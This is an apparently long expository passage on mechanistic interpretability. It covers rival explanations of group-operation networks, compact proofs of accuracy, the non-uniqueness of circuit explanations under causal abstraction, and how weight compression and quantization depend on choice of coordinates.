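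The output scores could not have settled the matter, because the accounts differ only in their claims about the neurons. If the network scores a candidate c by counting how many of the 25 cosets contain both ab and c, the score is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position. This equals the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, which is the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix for abc⁻¹, or the standard character plus 1. Counting shared cosets and multiplying standard matrices therefore give every candidate the same score, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice.

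### A finite set of vectors

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a pattern in the weights that both teams had missed. They call it a ρ-set, which is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ permute. For the rotations and reflections of a triangle, the three arrows from the centre to the corners are a ρ-set, because every rotation or reflection moves each arrow onto one of the three. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest useful ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

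Let x and y be the two inputs and z a candidate answer. In Wu and colleagues' account, each neuron has its own pair of vectors b and b′ from the ρ-set B, and all the neurons of a circuit share one further vector a. Apart from scaling, the left input contributes bᵀρ(x)a, the right input contributes −aᵀρ(y)b′, and the readout weight for z is −bᵀρ(z)b′. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair, so its score for z is

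f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

where the sum runs over all b and b′ in B.

A change of variables shows why this works. Let c = ρ(x⁻¹)b and c′ = ρ(y)b′. Since ρ only shuffles B, c and c′ also run over all of B, and the sum has the same terms in a different order. Substituting them gives

f(z | x, y) = −Σ cᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)c′ ReLU[aᵀ(c − c′)]

Now x and y appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy, so the circuit solves every problem in the same way and with the same margin. Wu and colleagues call this symmetry bi-equivariance. It requires that the vector a be the same in every neuron and that no pair be missing.

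It remains to show that the identity gets the highest score. Let g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, and let cᵢ be the i-th vector in the ρ-set. In the standard representation, the score of g is a constant minus a penalty, which is the sum of ReLU[aᵀ(cᵢ − cⱼ)] over every pair for which g sends j to i. The identity sends each vector to itself, so its penalty is zero, and no permutation can score higher because the terms are never negative. For example, take three vectors, with a chosen so that aᵀc₁, aᵀc₂ and aᵀc₃ are 1, 0 and −1. The identity has penalty 0, swapping the first two vectors or the last two gives penalty 1, and the other three permutations have penalty 2.

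This account explains both earlier observations. For each of the 120 permutations x, ρ(x⁻¹)b is one of five vectors, so the left input takes at most five values and is constant on cosets. It is also a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues saw. Wu and colleagues also prove a converse. If one embedding of a neuron is constant on the cosets of some nontrivial subgroup and is a weighted sum of the entries of one irreducible representation, it must be a projection of a ρ-set. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, the character of the standard representation is a sum of matrix entries, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it is not constant on the cosets of any nontrivial subgroup.

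The two accounts are compatible descriptions of a single embedding, and combining them gives the third. They disagreed about how the neurons work together, and both were incomplete on that point. The matrix account did not explain the ReLU step. The coset account allowed many choices of numbers that cancel in the right places, and most of these choices do not determine how the network should behave elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' formula relates the left, right and readout weights to each other, and the neurons to one another.

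Later theory supports part of this picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed networks that square their neurons' inputs instead of applying ReLU. They proved that, for any finite group and almost any random start, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if different). Within that representation, the neuron's weight matrices end up with rank one, and the readout matrix becomes proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had found the same two relations in trained ReLU networks. But the theorem doesn't require the vectors to belong to a ρ-set, so it explains the matrix part of the pattern better than the coset part.

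Wu and colleagues describe how ReLU neurons can add numbers by approximating an integral. Each neuron has its own phase φ, receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), and has a readout weight of cos(wc + 2φ) for the candidate c. Averaging over all phases gives a score proportional to the pizza formula. This takes a single sum over neurons instead of a sum over pairs, but the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| remains, so the margin varies between problems.

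### Which representations a network learns

In 50 training runs on S5, Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned the standard representation more often than the standard representation multiplied by the sign. This remained a puzzle because both have four dimensions, and the second gives better performance for the same total size of weights.

One possible answer is that the smallest useful ρ-set has five vectors for the standard representation and ten for its relative. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the first representation requires 25 neurons and the second requires 100.

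| Representation of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit | How often networks learned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2, by a shortcut | most often |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | most often |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 | less often |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | less often |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 12 | 144 | less often |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | never |

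Wu and colleagues report that ranking the representations by the size of their ρ-sets gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them, while ranking them by dimension doesn't. The matrix account gives no reason for this order, so the result favours the new account. But the explanation came after the data, and Chughtai and colleagues describe the three middle frequencies as roughly equal. A complete circuit for the second five-dimensional representation would also need 144 neurons, and the main network has 128. If all 50 networks were that size, those that learned this representation must have used an incomplete circuit.

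Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sequential Group Composition* that certain two-layer networks, starting from very small weights, learn one irreducible representation at a time. In their setting, the order depends on how the inputs encode the group elements.

### Compact proofs

Several accounts can thus seem to fit the weights of the same network, so researchers need a way to measure how much each one explains. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed turning an explanation into a proof that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. Anyone can prove this for a small model by checking every input, but someone who understands the model should be able to prove it with less work.

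Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, using 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that were more faithful to the model gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated with no pattern that a proof could exploit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that a tighter bound tends to need a longer proof. An explanation is better if it allows a shorter proof or a tighter bound without worsening the other.

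Wu and colleagues applied the method to their own account and to the coset account. Their program, the verifier, takes the network's weights and an explanation, and works in four steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealized network's margin, which is the lead of the correct answer over the best wrong one.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
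4. It counts the pairs for which the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must answer these correctly.

The bound is valid even if the explanation is false, because a poor explanation produces an idealized network far from the real one, and few pairs then pass. The second step takes little compute because bi-equivariance gives the idealized network the same margin for every pair, so the verifier needs to run it only once.

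They trained 100 networks on S5, each with 14,400 possible pairs of inputs.

| Method | Mean proved accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks it fits | 91.7% | not given separately |

The time to check every pair grows with the cube of the group's size, while the verifier's time grows with the square, so the verifier should save more time on larger groups. The timing does not include the search for an explanation, which Wu and colleagues ran several times for each network, keeping the version with the best bound.

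The average of 50.4 per cent is misleading because the verifier proved an accuracy near 100 per cent for about half the networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues found two causes of the failures, either of which breaks the change of variables. In some networks the vector a differed between neurons, and in others some of the pairs were missing. The networks with a varying a also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution.

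The figure of 91.7 per cent covers the networks with neither defect. Wu and colleagues identified the defects while investigating poor bounds, so the figure is not an independent test, but it does show that they can usually explain why a proof fails. The account covered a smaller share of the networks for other groups. One of the defects appeared in 48 per cent of the networks for the permutations of four objects and in 78 per cent of those for the even permutations of five.

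All 100 networks fitted both earlier observations, about cosets and about matrix entries, so an analyst who had checked only those would have thought every network was understood. The failed proofs showed that the new account did not yet explain nearly half of them.

### What a failed proof and a passed test are worth

Wu and colleagues say that the coset account's score of 0 per cent does not refute it. To get a proof from an explanation, someone has to translate it into a verifier, and there is no formal procedure for that. Where the coset account did not specify the weights, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case, and they concede that some of these assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. The coset verifier found a positive margin in its idealized networks, but the possible error was larger. A bound of zero may therefore mean only that the explanation is incomplete or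 the verifier is crude, though a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation.

Experiments on the network have the opposite weakness. The coset account made definite predictions about how certain changes would affect the networks, and Stander and colleagues had tested them. It predicted that swapping the left and right embeddings would ruin the answers, as would reversing the sign of one embedding. Reversing both signs would not, because the two numbers would still cancel. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, because a single neuron could then detect both positive and negative sums. All these predictions came true.

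Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no nontrivial subgroups, so these networks cannot use the coset algorithm.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
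| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every effect went in the same direction. The absolute value also lowered the loss in both cases, and Wu and colleagues' formula explains why. ReLU(u) equals u/2 + |u|/2. In the sum over pairs, the u/2 terms cancel and only the |u|/2 terms remain, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value roughly doubles the useful signal. Stander and colleagues regarded this result as evidence against matrix multiplication. It probably is, but it doesn't favour cosets over any other mechanism in which the u/2 terms cancel.

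The interventions could have refuted the coset account and did not, which is some evidence for it. But they couldn't distinguish it from at least one other algorithm. Several explanations can pass the same tests, so separating two of them requires an intervention for which they predict different results. Here, that would mean changing something that appears in only one of the accounts, such as the vector a in a few of the neurons.

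### Approximate cosets

The networks for S5 and for addition modulo 53 may have reacted alike because they work in similar ways. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that networks trained on a prime modulus use approximate cosets.

Suppose a neuron responds to the number a with cos(2πfa/n). If n = 66 and f = 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds identically to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form an exact coset. If n = 67 and f = 11, there are no such cosets, but adding 6 to a advances the wave by 66/67 of a turn, almost back to where it started. The neuron therefore responds to 0, 6 and 12 in nearly the same way. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset as a run of numbers connected by steps of this kind. In this example, the response is positive on a run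 of 33 of the 67 numbers.

They compare the whole network to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, because each remainder picks out a coset and only 10 belongs to both. In their account, a network does the same with approximate cosets. Each frequency gives high scores to a range of candidates, and when the scores are added up, the correct answer has the highest total.

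They prove that the number of random frequencies needed for the correct answer to lead every other by a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with n. For n = 59, their formula gives five frequencies for a 90 per cent chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew logarithmically with n, both in transformers of the supposed clock and pizza types and in MLPs. The exception is an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which uses about n/2 frequencies.

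This brings the clock, the pizza and the S5 coset circuits under one description, but loses detail. The definition allows a run of almost any length, and every cosine is positive on some run, so any network whose neurons respond in simple waves will fit. The falsifiable claims are that real neurons come close to such waves and that the number of frequencies grows so slowly.

Whether the clock and the pizza are one hypothesis or two then depends on what someone wants to predict. They are one hypothesis about how many frequencies a network will need, but two about which sums it is most likely to get wrong, because only the pizza formula predicts more errors when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle.

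## The view that current tests admit too many descriptions

The experiments that supported the coset account gave much the same results on networks that cannot use cosets. On the fifth view, this is normal because the usual tests for circuit explanations accept many that are incompatible with each other. Two descriptions that both pass may therefore not be equivalent, and both may be wrong.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data, together with the model's assumptions, leave only one possible value for each parameter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense. They call two explanations incompatible if both have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

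### Every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers usually either look for a circuit that gives the right answers without the rest of the network and then interpret its parts, or start with an algorithm and search the activations for its variables. Méloux and colleagues tried both methods on networks small enough for a computer to list the candidates. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

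| Question | What a candidate must do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the circuit unique? | answer every case correctly when run alone | 85 circuits pass |
| Does a circuit have one interpretation? | assign logic gates to neurons consistently from layer to layer | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Is the algorithm unique? | respond to interventions exactly as the network does | both algorithms tested pass |
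| Does an algorithm have one location? | the same | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

A simpler network shows how one circuit can have two interpretations. Its first layer computes u, the number of its two inputs that are 1, and v, the number that are 0. The second layer computes ReLU(u − v) and ReLU(v − u), and the output is 1 minus half their sum, which equals XOR. One analyst treats u and v as true only when they equal 2, and reads them as "both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". Another treats any positive value as true, and reads them as "at least one input is 1" and "at least one input is 0". Both readings correctly account for every later step on all four input combinations.

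These readings use different gates, so they are incompatible by Méloux and colleagues' definition. But in both, the two variables together distinguish the same three cases, and an analyst could translate one reading into the other. The readings differ only in what each neuron stands for by itself. Some of the 45,543 interpretations in the XOR example may differ no more than this.

The count of 85 circuits also overstates the variety, because one of them is the complete network, which contains all the others. The number of interpretations, however, is too low, because the team ignored trivial differences such as exchanging the labels 0 and 1, and did not let a gate correspond to several neurons.

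Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A language model handles far more inputs, and the result for several gates suggests that the extra inputs would rule out some explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers again had only three neurons each.

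### Neuron groups in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can test every part of a small group of neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers did not change the answer.

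Yavuz used three smaller models, with about 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first step alone, identifying the main character. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step. Overwriting random neurons never had this effect.

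Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest sufficient subset had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model.

This is weaker evidence for rival explanations than it may seem. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so a subset changes the answer when its total effect exceeds the model's original preference for the right answer. If that preference were 3 points and each of the 12 neurons removed 1 point, any four neurons would change the answer, so the 12 could be split into three separate groups that each work. A single account in which all 12 neurons contribute would cover all three groups. It would also explain why separate subsets were common when the preference was below 4 points (13 of 15 cases) and less common when it was higher (4 of 13),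 though Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data.

Another of Yavuz's experiments is more troubling for the usual tests. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the preference for the correct capital city by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. But the chosen neurons have nearly the same values whatever the question, so replacing their values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Setting them to zero had removed a constant that the model relies on. Without the replacement test, an analyst might have concluded that these neurons store the capital.

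### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is stricter than matching outputs. It requires that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes whether the objects match in the first pair (B₁) and in the second (B₂), then answers yes if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

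Suppose both pairs match in one input, so the answer is yes, but only the first pair matches in another. Copying B₂ from the second input into the first changes the algorithm's answer to no. To test a network, researchers run it on both inputs, copy the part that supposedly stores B₂ from the second run into the first, and check whether the output also becomes no. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

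A variable seldom corresponds to its own set of neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the swaps succeed. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the matching task, no set of neurons corresponded directly to the variables, but a rotation was enough to find them.

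*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A constructive abstraction also specifies these locations, by giving each variable its own separate block of the network's variables.

### The triviality theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network then passes, under all swaps between inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

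1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. This is true of text.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

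The second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random starting weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues expect it to hold in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Since the inputs are countable, so are the activation vectors that a layer produces in normal use. There are uncountably many real numbers, so one can choose a map in which each coordinate takes a different value for every input. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input. One can therefore assign one coordinate to B₁ and another to B₂, and look up each variable's value in a table.

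A swap combines coordinates from different inputs. If the combination never occurs in normal use, the map can convert it back into any activation vector not already assigned to another combination. By the third assumption, some activation vectors lead to the answer the algorithm prescribes for the swap. There are uncountably many such vectors but only countably many combinations, so each combination can have its own vector, and the map remains invertible. Every swap then gives the prescribed answer. The spare coordinates carry the values of earlier variables to later layers.

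The map is in effect a list of the algorithm's outputs for every possible swap, so a perfect score shows only that the later layers can produce each output when given a suitable vector.

### What trained maps can do

Training may be unable to find a map that exists in theory, so Sutter and colleagues trained small invertible neural networks as maps. On the matching task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, and an analyst could take this as evidence about where the network stores B₁ and B₂. With the more flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80 per cent even when the network under study had random weights.

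Another experiment used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The text names two people, then one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear. The two smallest models never learn the task, but maps could still align them with the algorithm. When the weights were random, maps aligned models of every size with the algorithm at 100 per cent accuracy.

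The theorem does not cover those random models, because they fail its fifth assumption. The map must have learned to do the task itself. The experiments are more worrying than the theorem in one respect, because they show that ordinary training can find a misleading map. But training doesn't always find one. For an algorithm that first copies one of the four objects, accuracy on the matching task stayed near 50 per cent, about chance, with every kind of map.

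### Restricting the maps to linear ones

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, which have too few parameters to store a separate answer for every swap. Geiger and colleagues add that later parts of a system can easily use information that is available linearly. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability, though it was sometimes higher.

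Linear maps can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An extra neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so gender cannot affect the verb. Suppose the neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Then "the man" gives (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1).

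An analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees and swaps the coordinate along (1, 1). Replacing its value for "the woman" with its value for "the man" adds 2 to both numbers, which gives (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. The rotated coordinate combines a direction that only records gender with one that only controls the verb, so the swap wrongly suggests that the model uses gender to choose the verb. Swapping either number alone would not change the verb, because the neuron has no effect and both subjects are singular. Those separate swaps expose the error, but the analyst has to know which two directions to separate.

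Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, the same team found such false features in trained language models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. Requiring a map to be linear therefore rules out the theorem's construction, but it does not guarantee that a successful map describes the model.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further safeguards. Each variable should have a separate part of the system, tests should penalize maps that omit real causal influences, and experimenters should change several variables at once. It concludes that these safeguards reduce the problem but don't remove it.

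### Counting complexity and testing new cases

Researchers could penalize complex maps rather than ban them. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, but maps with one or two layers became nearly perfect only later, as the model learned the naming task. Researchers can therefore learn something about a model from how complex a map needs to be. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers who use probes had the same argument earlier and did not settle it.

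Comparing a trained model with one that has random weights avoids part of this difficulty, because it doesn't require deciding how heavily to penalize complexity. If a map scores 100 per cent on an untrained model, the same score on a trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The result of the comparison still depends on the kind of map used.

Another reply is that an explanation should work on cases that were not used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, apparently because the map had learned facts about particular names. But such maps worked on new examples with familiar names, so the strength of this test depends on how much the new cases differ from the training cases.

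Geiger and colleagues' reply centres on generalization. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They accept the theorem's conclusion and are willing to say that the network implements all these algorithms, because each map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using B₁ and B₂, the same algorithm should also work for arrows once the child can tell up from down. An explanation that doesn't cover arrows leaves out the ability that psychologists wanted to understand.

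### When two interpretations are equivalent

These replies concern whether an explanation is good, not whether two explanations are the same. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two interpretations that fit the same network may therefore not be equivalent, because another network could implement only one of them.

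In the XOR example, both readings fit the earlier network, but they are not equivalent if each variable has to match a single neuron. A network in which u is positive only if both inputs are 1, and v only if both are 0, then fits the reading "both" and "neither" but not the reading "at least one".

Sun and Toneva also define a distance between two interpretations. They match each implementation of either interpretation with the closest implementation of the other, and the distance is the largest gap between any matched pair. It is zero when the two interpretations have the same set of implementations.

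Their test, called congruity, compares two models without anyone having to name the algorithm. It first makes variants of each model by changing components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the interpretation intact. It then checks whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Closeness here means how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other and back, so a rotation of the coordinates makes no difference. After n rounds, the score is

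1 − |s/n − 1|

where s counts how often a model was at least as close to its own variant, with two comparisons per round. If this always happens, s is 2n and the score is 0. If it happens half the time, s is n and the score is 1, which means that the activations give no sign of two different interpretations.

Sun and Toneva checked the test against known answers by writing six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list and two count its entries. They turned each program into 100 transformers with various architectures. Pairs of transformers with the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are.

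They then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on the naming task, where earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier work, but models in one family also share much of their design and training, which could by itself make their activations similar. Running the test also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so if several circuits pass the usual tests, the choice among them could affect the score.

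Sun and Toneva prove a lower bound on the distance between interpretations:

distance ≥ (difference in activations − slack) / (L + 1)

The slack covers differences in the models' outputs and the error in treating their activations as linear. L limits how much a small change in the circuit can alter the activations, so a large difference in activations implies different interpretations. Similar activations are weaker evidence that the interpretations are the same, and little evidence when an interpretation is vague, because the corresponding upper bound grows with the variety of networks that implement each interpretation.

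Sun and Toneva's definition also depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If there were no restriction, the triviality theorem implies that nearly all algorithms for a task would share their implementations and so count as equivalent. The definition therefore cannot replace a restriction on the maps.

### Principled restrictions and conventions

Some restrictions follow from what an explanation claims. If an explanation describes an algorithm with two variables that can change independently, it implies that the network can vary two things independently too, so it is reasonable to require a separate part of the network for each. Someone who claims that a circuit handles names in general should test it on names that were not used to fit the map. The comparison with random weights is also justified, because the claim is about what the network learned.

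Allowing only linear maps is sound for claims about what the next weight matrix can extract from its inputs, because it can only compute weighted sums of them. The restriction is less sound for claims about the whole network, since later layers can compute nonlinear functions. Allowing only rotations is harder to defend inside an attention head. Any invertible change of basis there gives an equivalent head, and a rotation in one version may correspond to a more general linear map in another, so two versions of the same head could get different scores.

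Limits on the number of layers in a map are conventions, and so is the rule of choosing the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should disqualify an otherwise good explanation, and in their experiments sparsity did not single out one candidate. They also consider the pragmatic option of accepting several incompatible explanations if all of them predict or control the network well enough. That may be reasonable for a stated use, but the explanations may no longer agree when applied to a different one.

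## Does the choice affect what can be predicted?

The choice between exactly equivalent descriptions seemingly cannot affect what can be predicted, because they imply the same output for every input. An analyst who derives a prediction from one description can translate it into the terms of the other. The same argument applies to reparameterizations, as long as the prediction concerns only outputs.

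The argument is valid, but it concerns everything the descriptions imply, and people may not manage to work all of that out. An explanation in suitable terms can shorten a proof of a network's accuracy, and Feynman found that equivalent theories suggested different modifications. The argument also assumes that the analyst uses the whole description with exact numbers. In practice, people shorten descriptions and computers round numbers, and after either step, two descriptions that were equivalent may describe different functions.

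### Dropping the parts that look small

In the two-unit example, the exact output is 3. If an analyst simplifies the description by dropping the second coordinate, the result is 2 in the original coordinates but still 3 after the change of coordinates D. For a general activation (a, b), this simplification causes an error of b in the original coordinates and no error in the new ones.

Engineers face the same problem when they compress a weight matrix. They usually start from its singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and sends the result along one direction of the output. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (2026) restates a standard theorem that keeping the r parts with the largest singular values gives the smallest squared error in the weights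 that any matrix of rank r can achieve. But this doesn't necessarily give the smallest error in the layer's outputs.

For example, suppose a layer doubles its first input and passes on the second unchanged. Its singular values are 2 and 1, so an engineer who keeps only the part with the larger singular value will drop the second. If the first input is typically ±0.1 and the second ±10, this changes the output by 10, while dropping the first part would have changed it by only 0.2.

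Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Sum SVD*, use a method that takes the inputs into account. Let W be the weight matrix, let the columns of X be a sample of inputs, and choose S so that SSᵀ = XXᵀ. For any replacement W′,

‖WX − W′X‖² = ‖(W − W′)S‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. They prove that truncating WS and then multiplying by S⁻¹ gives the smallest output error on the sample for a given rank. In the example, the singular values of WS are proportional to 0.2 and 10, so the engineer now drops the right part.

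This method also makes the input coordinates irrelevant. Applying D to the inputs turns W into WD⁻¹ and S into DS, so their product remains WS. The result still depends on the sample of inputs and on how the engineer measures output errors.

How error is measured matters a great deal for the readout matrix, which produces a language model's token scores. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) took the 5 per cent of directions with the smallest singular values in this matrix and replaced the final vector's component along them with its average. In all ten models tested, this changed the scores less than equally large changes to the vector in random directions did, but on average it changed the predicted probabilities and raised the loss several times as much.

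The reason is that ordinary distance between two lists of scores counts every pair of tokens equally, while the prediction depends mostly on differences between the few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the difference between the scores for "cup" and "glass" can reverse the prediction. The same change between two implausible words has almost no effect. Xu also truncated the readout itself. Dropping its smallest singular values changed the scores less than random truncation did but increased the loss more.

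The effect was uneven. In only 47 to 68 per cent of documents, depending on the model, did the prediction change more than it did under random changes, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. The effect comes from using a metric on the scores that ignores how likely each token is. An arbitrary choice of axes isn't the cause, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change which directions have the smallest singular values.

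### Rounding the numbers

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Four bits allow only 16 levels. A common scheme spaces the levels evenly around zero, with a step of one seventh of the largest entry in the vector.

Suppose the activation is (14, 0.9). The rounding step is 2, so the vector rounds to (14, 0), and a readout that uses only the second unit gives 0 instead of 0.9. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the activation into (9.26, 10.54). The step is now 1.51, and the vector rounds to (9.03, 10.54). With the readout rotated to match, the output is 1.06, which is much closer to 0.9.

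Bento and Seabra state the general point in two lines. If θ stands for the original weights, θ_R for the rotated weights and Q for rounding, then

ŷ(x; θ_R) = ŷ(x; θ), but in general ŷ(x; Q(θ_R)) ≠ ŷ(x; Q(θ))

where ŷ is the model's output for the input x. The largest possible rounding error is proportional to the largest entry. A rotation preserves a vector's length but can spread it over all d coordinates, which at best reduces the largest entry to the length divided by √d.

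Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, applied 100 random rotations to LLaMA-2 7B and then rounded the weights and activations to four bits. Before rounding, none of the rotations changes the model's output. After rounding, average accuracy on reasoning tasks differed by 13 percentage points between the best and worst rotations. The gap was 6 points among random Hadamard matrices, whose entries differ only in sign.

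QuaRot, an earlier method by Ashkboos and colleagues, uses random Hadamard matrices. SpinQuant instead trains some of the rotations to reduce the rounded model's loss while the underlying weights stay fixed. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all at four bits, it reached 64.0 per cent on LLaMA-2 7B, compared with 66.9 per cent for the unrounded model and 37.1 per cent for simple rounding without rotation. Both methods also rotate activations inside the MLPs. The earlier weights can't absorb this rotation, so the model has to compute it on every run.

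*SignRot* (Gim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for these methods and for DartQuant, which trains rotations to give the activations a convenient distribution. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks at four bits. In every case the levels for activations run from the smallest entry to the largest instead of being centred on zero.

| Model | Unrounded | QuaRot (random) | SpinQuant (trained) | DartQuant (trained) |
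|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 69.79% | 66.62% | 66.27% | 66.98% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 73.23% | 67.16% | 67.96% | 69.27% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 79.95% | 72.28% | 71.15% | 76.39% |

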